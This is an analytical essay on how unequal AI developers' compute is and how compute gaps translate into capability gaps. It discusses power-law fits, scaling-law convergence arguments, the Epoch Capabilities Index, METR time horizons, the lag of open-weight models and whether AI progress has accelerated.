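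Missing developers can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on where the cutoff is. If the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon each had 700,000 H100e, slightly more than SpaceXAI, including them would raise the Hill estimate from 1.3 to 1.8. Adding only Z.ai, at 20,000 H100e, and using it as the cutoff would instead lower the estimate to 0.25, because the calculation would treat the wide range between Z.ai and SpaceXAI as empty. Economists studying firm sizes had a similar problem. Dodds notes that company data missing many small firms had supported Gibrat's lognormal, whereas Robert Axtell's census data fitted a power law.

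A ceiling on supply makes the tail look thinner. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running worldwide, which would limit any developer to 26 times SpaceXAI's compute. In a large sample that followed Zipf's law up to that limit, the Hill estimate would be 1.15 instead of 1. If the limit were five times SpaceXAI's compute, the estimate would be about 1.7.

A ceiling bends the log–log plot downwards at the top, as a lognormal does. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a gradual cutoff at large sizes fitted better than a pure one in nearly half of their datasets. A test that compares only a Pareto and a lognormal could therefore favour the lognormal even if developers' growth followed a power-law process until they ran short of chips.

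### One shape, many mechanisms

Even confirming a power law would not show what caused it, because several mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Telling them apart requires panel data, meaning records of the same developers over several years.

| Mechanism | What panel data should show |
|---|---|
| Regular additions | Small developers receive compute every year that does not depend on their size, so they grow faster in percentage terms |
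| A floor | Developers that fall to the minimum size recover instead of closing |
| Exit and replacement | New developers start small, and the largest tend to be the oldest |
| Very large founding investments | Many of the largest developers started near the top |
| A lasting advantage | The same developers grow faster than the rest year after year |

*Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution* (2008) tested whether random growth could explain the heavy tail in the sizes of software packages in Debian, a Linux operating system. It measured a package's size by the number of links from other packages. Between releases, packages grew in proportion to their size. Average growth rose in proportion to the time between releases, and the standard deviation of growth rose with the square root of that time, as random growth predicts. The sizes of new packages had a thinner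 tail than Zipf's law predicts, so the heavy tail did not simply come from the sizes at which packages entered.

*Predicted and Verified Deviation from Zipf's Law in Growing Social Networks* (2010) went further and predicted the exponent. It measured the average growth rate of projects on the website Amazee, the volatility of that growth and the rate at which projects ended, and put these into the formula for random growth with entry and exit. The result matched the exponent of the actual project sizes. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the shape of the distribution alone, because the prediction was based on how projects grew and ended, not their sizes.

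The same calculation for AI developers would be imprecise. If relative growth has a standard deviation of s = 0.5 and the true exponent is 1.4, the formula ζ = 2m/s² implies that a typical developer's log relative size falls by m = 0.175 a year. With 50 annual growth rates, the standard error would be about 0.07 for m and 10% for s, so the predicted exponent would have a standard error of about 0.6. The differences listed in the table might be easier to detect, especially those in how new developers start and whether small ones receive regular additions.

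A panel would have to cover small developers as well as large ones. Eeckhout found that growth between 1990 and 2000 was unrelated to size across 19,361 American cities and towns. This did not settle whether city sizes follow a power law or a lognormal, because the explanations for both start from proportional growth. They differ in what happens to the smallest places, which we cannot learn from growth rates among the largest.

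## How differences in compute become differences in capability

Inequality in capability depends on both the distribution of compute and the curve that links compute to the measure of capability used. A developer with ten times as much compute as another does not have models that are ten times as good in any obvious sense. Depending on the curve, the same Pareto tail in compute can produce a thinner power law, an exponential tail or no tail in capability.

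### What the curve does to the tail

If developers' compute C has a Pareto tail with exponent ζ, and capability K depends only on compute, then the compute required for each level of capability determines the tail of K.

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, K = k × ln C, a developer exceeds level y only if its compute exceeds e^(y/k). The chance of this is

P(K > y) ∝ (e^(y/k))^(−ζ) = e^(−ζy/k).

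This is an exponential tail, which is not heavy. (If compute were lognormal, capability would follow a bell curve.)

If capability rises as a power of compute, K = C^β, exceeding y requires compute above y^(1/β), so

P(K > y) ∝ y^(−ζ/β).

If the distribution of compute across developers has a Pareto tail with exponent ζ, and capability is proportional to compute raised to the power β, then capability also has a Pareto tail, with exponent ζ/β. For example, if ζ = 1 and capability rises with the square root of compute (β = 1/2), the exponent for capability is 2, so capability is less unequal than compute. A β above 1 would make capability more unequal than compute.

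Finally, the measure may have a ceiling, as in K = K_max − a × C^(−α). No developer can exceed K_max, so the tail disappears and the largest developers bunch together just below the limit.

The table applies the three curves to a distribution with ζ = 1, where the smallest developer has 1 unit of compute. The last column uses α = 0.155.

| Developer | Compute | K = log₁₀ C | K = √C | Distance left to the ceiling |
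|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 70% |
| Top 1% | 100 | 2 | 10 | 49% |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 34% |

### The argument that capabilities converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a curve with a ceiling to argue that developers with little compute will end up with models nearly as good as the best. Their main measure is loss, which is low when a language model gives a high probability to the word (or part of a word) that comes next in a text. For a model that uses its training compute C efficiently, they take

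L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which is multiplied by r^(−0.155) when compute is multiplied by r. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If their training runs differed by the same factor, OpenAI's reducible loss would be about 15% lower. Ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes almost ninety times as much.

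The same percentage increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount as compute grows. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers it by 0.043, from 1.84 to 1.80, while going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ lowers it by only 0.021. Gundlach and colleagues translate these differences in loss into the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts human writing better. With a 5% error rate, their formula gives about 62 tokens (words or parts of words) for the first pair of models and 126 for the second.

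They then compare two developers that both start with $1,000 for training. One never spends more. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from chips that offer 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and from algorithms that make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. The gap in loss after t years is

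1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)],

where C₀ is the starting compute of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Years | Ratio of spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, although the difference in spending keeps growing. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. By year 20, the larger developer would be spending roughly the world's annual economic output for almost no advantage in loss. Its spending would have to level off long before that, which would make the gap even smaller.

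Running a model gets cheaper even faster than training one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the model size a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year, until the user can afford the best model available. Their data on commercial models support this assumption. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

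The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data. Developers have relied more and more on such training since 2024.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question a year later with two co-authors. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the convergence depends on the measure. They call a measure P "meek" if, for any two growth rates a < b,

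P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows,

and "mighty" if the gap persists. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (given some weak conditions on its shape). The two developers above show why the boundary is there. The gap between them in ln C widens by 1.27 every year, while the gap in ln ln C settles at 0.66. Only something that grows more slowly still would let the gap vanish.

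Many measures with a ceiling have a close relative without one:

| With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Chance of beating a given opponent | Playing strength, on a scale where doubling it doubles the odds of winning |
| Chance of completing a task of fixed length | Length of task completed half the time |

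A simple calculation connects the measures in the last row. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and an AI model fails at each step with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of steps and 138 for one that fails at 0.5%. On a ten-step task, the two models succeed 90% and 95% of the time. If both failure rates then fall by a factor of ten, the success rates on the ten-step task rise to 99.0% and 99.5%, and the longest tasks grow to 693 and 1,386 steps. The same improvement therefore makes the gap in success rate about ten times smaller and the gap in task length ten times larger.

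Fogelson and colleagues argue that the error rate falls roughly as a power of compute, C^(−α). If so, the distribution of capability across the same developers can take three forms, depending on how capability is measured. Success rates have a ceiling and therefore no tail. Nines of reliability rise with ln C and have an exponential tail. Task lengths rise as C^α and have a Pareto tail with exponent ζ/α, where ζ is the Pareto exponent of compute.

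Which measure matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours mainly wants it to be right within that interval, and will notice less and less difference between models. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep paying for the leader. If a contract goes to whichever model is best, even a tiny lead wins all of it. The theorem doesn't cover such winner-takes-all rewards, because they depend on rivals' capability as well as the developer's own.

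The theorem also applies only to the long run. The gap on a meek measure normally widens before it narrows, and that can take many years. The theorem also requires some progress in algorithms and hardware to reach everyone. If leading labs kept all their improvements secret, smaller developers would catch up much more slowly.

### How the ECI and time horizon are estimated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the benchmarks by assuming that every score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve:

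score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability (no longer its compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above and 95% if it is three units above.

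The fitting procedure searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix the zero and the unit of the scale. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

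Time horizon is a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks from some 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where this isn't possible, estimate the time.
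2. Let each AI model try every task several times, and record whether it passes.
3. Fit a logistic curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of human time, and read off the length at which it crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

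The tasks are now too easy for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it last added a model to its page in May 2026.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how both measures depend on compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of ln(training compute). Across models with both scores, time horizon in minutes was roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58). Together these imply

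time horizon ∝ compute^(3.69 × 0.168) = compute^0.62.

If training compute had a Pareto tail with ζ = 1, capability on the ECI would have an exponential tail, and time horizon would have a Pareto tail with exponent 1/0.62, or about 1.6. The table converts three leads in compute into differences in capability, assuming equally good algorithms. The 28-fold lead is the ratio of Anthropic's compute spending to MiniMax's in 2025. The ECI column uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the time horizon, and the last column uses the frontier's average gain of 0.55 units a year.

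| Lead in compute | Reducible loss | ECI | Time horizon | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 15% lower | 5 points | 1.9 times | 4 months |
| 10 | 30% lower | 10 points | 4.2 times | 8 months |
| 28 | 40% lower | 15 points | 7.9 times | 12 months |

These figures are rough. The slope of 0.168 is an average of three values between 0.12 and 0.20, so a tenfold lead could be worth from 6 to 10 months. None of the three families includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

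On this scale, better algorithms would raise the capability of the fixed-budget developer from the convergence argument by about 0.30 units a year, and cheaper chips would add 0.06. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so the developer would fall another four months behind every year, even though its loss would be getting closer to the frontier's.

### Why neither scale has a natural unit

The best models improve by a roughly constant number of points a year on the ECI, and exponentially on the time-horizon scale. These trends can describe the same progress, even though their graphs suggest very different futures.

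To see why, replace each capability C with H = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D. The equation for a benchmark score becomes

score = σ(α × (ln H − ln T)).

The new equation predicts exactly the same scores as the old one, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But a gain of one unit of C a year becomes a 2.7-fold increase in H a year. Time horizon is based on the new equation, with H as the model's horizon and T as the length of the task. The ECI is in effect a logarithmic scale, while time horizon is not. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-type scores explain 85% of the variation in log time horizon.

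Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equality comes from the logistic curve, which makes the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with α = 1 equal to the step from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve would space the models differently, and if each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine little more than the models' order. Intelligence tests have the same problem. Their designers choose the scale to make scores follow a bell curve, so nobody can say whether the step from IQ 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

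Time horizon may share this limitation, even though hours are a real unit. It measures tasks by how long people take to do them, and that time rises steeply with difficulty. A child, an engineer and a mathematician may differ by factors of hundreds in how long they need for the same problem, but few people would call the mathematician hundreds of times more capable. The exponential trend in time horizon could therefore come from how human working time grows with difficulty rather than from explosive progress in AI.

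Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the increase was 5.4 points, compared with 24 points from the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

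Whether capability gains are heavy-tailed therefore depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that the gains from one leading model to the next follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 ECI points, which has a thin tail. If every 5 points doubles the time horizon, the same gains multiply the time horizon by factors that follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.6, which has a heavy tail. On a benchmark where both models already score above 95%, any gain is smaller than 5 percentage points.

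Some scales have a practical meaning that does not depend on which curve a statistician chooses. Effective compute measures how many times more computing an older method would need to match a new model. Cost measures the money needed to do a given job, and task length is at least related to how employers pay for work. A claim about heavy tails on one of these scales can be true or false and can matter for a decision.

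When capability is measured in effective compute, a developer's capability is its compute multiplied by its efficiency, so inequality in capability depends on differences in both. If efficiency has a thin tail, capability has the same ζ as compute far out in the tail. Among a few leading labs, however, differences in efficiency can easily outweigh differences in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* examined 809 models released up to March 2025 and found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

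The reply does not justify statements about capability in general, because the practical scales give different results. By the estimates above, ten times the effective compute gives about four times the task length. But a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to an employer. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work in most jobs.

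### How closely compute-poor developers follow

Measuring a capability gap as a lag in time avoids the problem of units. Stretching the scale does not change the date on which a leading model first reached a given score. That date can change only if a different choice of tests ranks the models in a different order.

Most evidence on lags concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are an imperfect stand-in for compute-poor developers because, although many come from Chinese companies with small compute budgets, Amazon and OpenAI have released some too. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

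| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

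The lag is shorter on broad indices than on specialised tests, perhaps partly because developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on 9 public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on 8 benchmarks whose questions are secret. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the ECI gap look too small.

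Sources disagree on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025, whereas AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index shrank much more, from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. However, it measures the lag on the day a record-setting open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. A month later, no better open model had appeared and the lag had grown to 93 days.

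The choice of index affects even the order of the models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, it was only level with Claude Fable 5.1.

A lag in months can also understate the distance to the frontier, because progress comes in steps. Epoch AI puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about five months had passed since Gemini 3 Pro jumped past that level to 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4, which was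 7.8 points higher than Kimi K2.6.

Based on compute alone, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should lag them by around eight months. The private benchmarks suggest that compute-poor developers do lag by about that much. The ECI suggests a lag of only four months, which corresponds to a threefold difference in compute. If the ECI is the better guide, these developers would have to be making up another factor of three through greater efficiency.

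Individual models also fit the second reading. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scored 150. Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 147.4. The uncertainty intervals for all three scores overlap, so their order is uncertain, but differences in compute this large should have produced gaps of around ten points.

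Over longer periods, compute still matters most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers. Lasting differences between companies account for 14–18% of the variation across all models.

Epoch AI considered how a developer with a tenfold compute disadvantage might catch up. Inventing better algorithms probably favours the richer labs, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying other labs' ideas helps, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But richer labs can copy ideas too, and a lab that copies still needs months for a new training run.

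Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising of the three. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, though probably not by a factor of ten.

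Leading labs can limit distillation by keeping their best models private. They may also be further ahead than public comparisons show. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The gap in what models can do can grow even when the lag between developers stays constant. If time horizons double every five months, a developer four months behind has a horizon of 1.1 hours when the leader's is 2 hours, and 9.2 hours when the leader's is 16. The difference grows from under an hour to almost seven hours. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes the commercial result as "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task falls sharply, but by then the best closed models have moved on to more valuable ones.

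## How large individual capability gains are

How much a single release can change the gaps between developers depends on how heavy the tail of capability gains is. If the tail is light, each new leading model is slightly better than the last, and a developer four months behind stays about four months behind. A heavy tail means that an occasional model brings several years' worth of normal progress at once, which can make every earlier comparison obsolete.

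For a single quantity that grows over time, the counterpart of random growth is a random walk with drift:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1).

Here y is the logarithm of performance, μ is the drift (the average gain per period), and n is a random shock. This is Gibrat's law for one unit, with the log growth factor split into μ and n.

### How predictable other technologies have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. Forecasters more often fit a straight line to log cost and treat departures from it as temporary. In a random walk, each shock is permanent because the next year's change starts from the cost after the shock.

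Their forecasts extend the average change over the past m years for another τ years. The shocks of those τ years add up, with variance K²τ if K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The estimated drift is also wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. Together,

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

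| Years ahead | Drift from 5 years of data | Drift from 16 years of data | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

With five years of data, four fifths of the error variance at 20 years comes from the badly estimated drift.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past date, using only earlier data. This gave 6,391 forecasts with m = 5. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model matched them when 63% of each shock carried over into the following year, which gives successive changes a correlation of 0.45. Heavy-tailed shocks explained the errors less well, because in simulations they raised errors mainly at short horizons, while the real errors were also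 larger than predicted at long horizons.

The same data support a constant drift. Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 years, by about as much as expected under constant drift. If the drift had changed over time, older data would have made forecasts less accurate, and a short window would have worked best. Some technologies had breaks in their trends, but these were too small or too rare to make the forecasts much worse. The sample is biased towards steady progress, though, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement.

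Forecasting progress from one of its drivers instead of from time may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on time. When one missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Separating shocks from measurement error

Applying the model to AI requires separating real shocks from errors in the scores. Suppose that real shocks have variance s² and that each score contains an independent error u with variance e². The measured gain is then

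gain(t) = μ + n(t) + u(t) − u(t−1),

and its variance is s² + 2e². Each error enters two successive gains with opposite signs. A score that is too high makes the gain leading up to it too large and the next one too small, so successive gains have a covariance of −e² and a correlation of

−e² / (s² + 2e²).

The correlation is zero if the scores are exact, −1/3 if errors and shocks are equally large, and −1/2 if there are no real shocks.

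Epoch AI has published scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The table shows the best score available at the end of each half-year.

| End of | Best model so far | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | – |
| June 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 9.6 |
| December 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 0 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
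| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 6.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 10.0 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 6.5 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 5.2 |

Successive gains in the table have a correlation of −0.37, which, taken literally, implies that the error variance is 1.4 times the shock variance. But with only eight gains, the standard error is about 0.35, so the data are consistent both with scores that have no measurement error and with variation in gains that comes entirely from measurement error.

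The timing of releases also contributes. No model set a record in the second half of either 2022 or 2023, and a large gain followed each pause. If a lab finishes a model in December and releases it in January, the December score is too low and the next gain too large, just as with a measurement error. Persistent shocks like those Farmer and Lafond found move the correlation in the opposite direction and can hide measurement errors.

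A year's shock would have a standard deviation of 5.4 points if all the variation in half-yearly gains were real, and 2.8 points after removing the error implied by the correlation. The average gain, or drift, was 11 points a year, so the shocks were between a quarter and a half as large as the drift. Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, the shocks were typically at least three quarters as large. Relative to its average pace, the AI frontier has therefore moved more steadily than is typical of those technologies.

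Measuring the same models twice is a more direct way to find errors. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Individual models' horizons changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise in the runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises estimated annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

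Two months later, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Errors like this one don't show up in the correlation formula, because an error that affects successive models equally cancels out of the gains, and one that grows from model to model looks like drift.

### Has the drift changed?

Epoch AI used its ECI scores to test whether the pace of capability gains had changed. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% range 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). Two lines were 13.5 times better supported than one on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration,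 of 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizons.

The slower early pace is estimated from only six records, and early scores are the least certain (GPT-4's interval, for example, runs from 115 to 133). Fitting lines also treats departures from the trend as temporary. In a random walk they persist, so chance alone can make progress fast for two years and slow for the next two. The difference between Epoch AI's two slopes is only 1.3 standard errors if all the variation in half-yearly gains is real, and nearly two if much of it is error, as the correlation suggests. Epoch AI also chose the date of the slope change that fitted best, which makes the contrast look stronger than it is.

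Later data support the faster pace. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, 5.4 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score five months earlier, which is a rate of about 13 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended the test to four measures and eight possible curves. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

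The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on a benchmark index called the AECI (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, and the range is about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration,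 but it has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Two changes of pace in about two years would make AI progress less regular than progress in the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. A forecaster would then do better with a short window of recent data, even though it gives a noisier estimate of the drift.

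### How the choice of data changes the gains

Epoch AI prepared the scores in four ways and reached the same conclusion about acceleration each time, but the sizes of individual gains depend heavily on which way is used.

| Method | Data points | Effect on gain sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | All gains are positive, and frequent releases make them smaller |
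| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Fewer and larger gains |
| Daily maximum | The best score available each day | No gain on most days, then a sudden jump |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between one record and the next | Each gain is spread over the wait before it |

The ECI rose by 24.2 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is one gain if we count only OpenAI's main numbered models, but ten gains averaging 2.4 points if we count every new record. Interpolating between records also produces very different daily gains. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.8 points after 352 days, and o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.7 points after seven days. The daily gains in these two intervals differ by a factor of almost 180, mostly because of when companies chose to release their models.

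Counting only records also favours lucky scores. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the measured gain will include this excess. A slightly better model released next may then fail to set a record, so its gain won't be counted.

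### The sigmoid alternative

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, also rises exponentially at first, but then it slows and levels off. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons fit such a curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had peaked on 6 June 2025.

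Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because they chose its parameters to minimise squared errors in minutes, which depend mostly on the few models with the longest horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested the curve on the same data they used to fit it.

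A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its maximum at its steepest point. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 110 minutes in July, so the curve implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a time horizon of 293 minutes, although the interval around that estimate included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 719 minutes in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, which showed that the simple sigmoid was wrong.

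Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which capability is a product of two sigmoids:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability).

In this growth model, base ability comes from pretraining and reasoning ability from later training. The model's estimates put the steepest growth in base ability in November 2024 and the steepest growth in reasoning ability in June 2026. A proof shows that a product of sigmoids can keep growing fast as long as new components arrive, because each takes over as the one before it levels off. Progress in the model therefore stops only if breakthroughs stop arriving.

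This version's forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then plateaus, but no plateau had appeared by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A four-month doubling time implies that horizons grew about 2.2-fold between early July and the update, whereas the two-part model predicts little growth.

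Progress is weaker where a computer can't check the answer. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend may therefore describe only part of what AI models can do.

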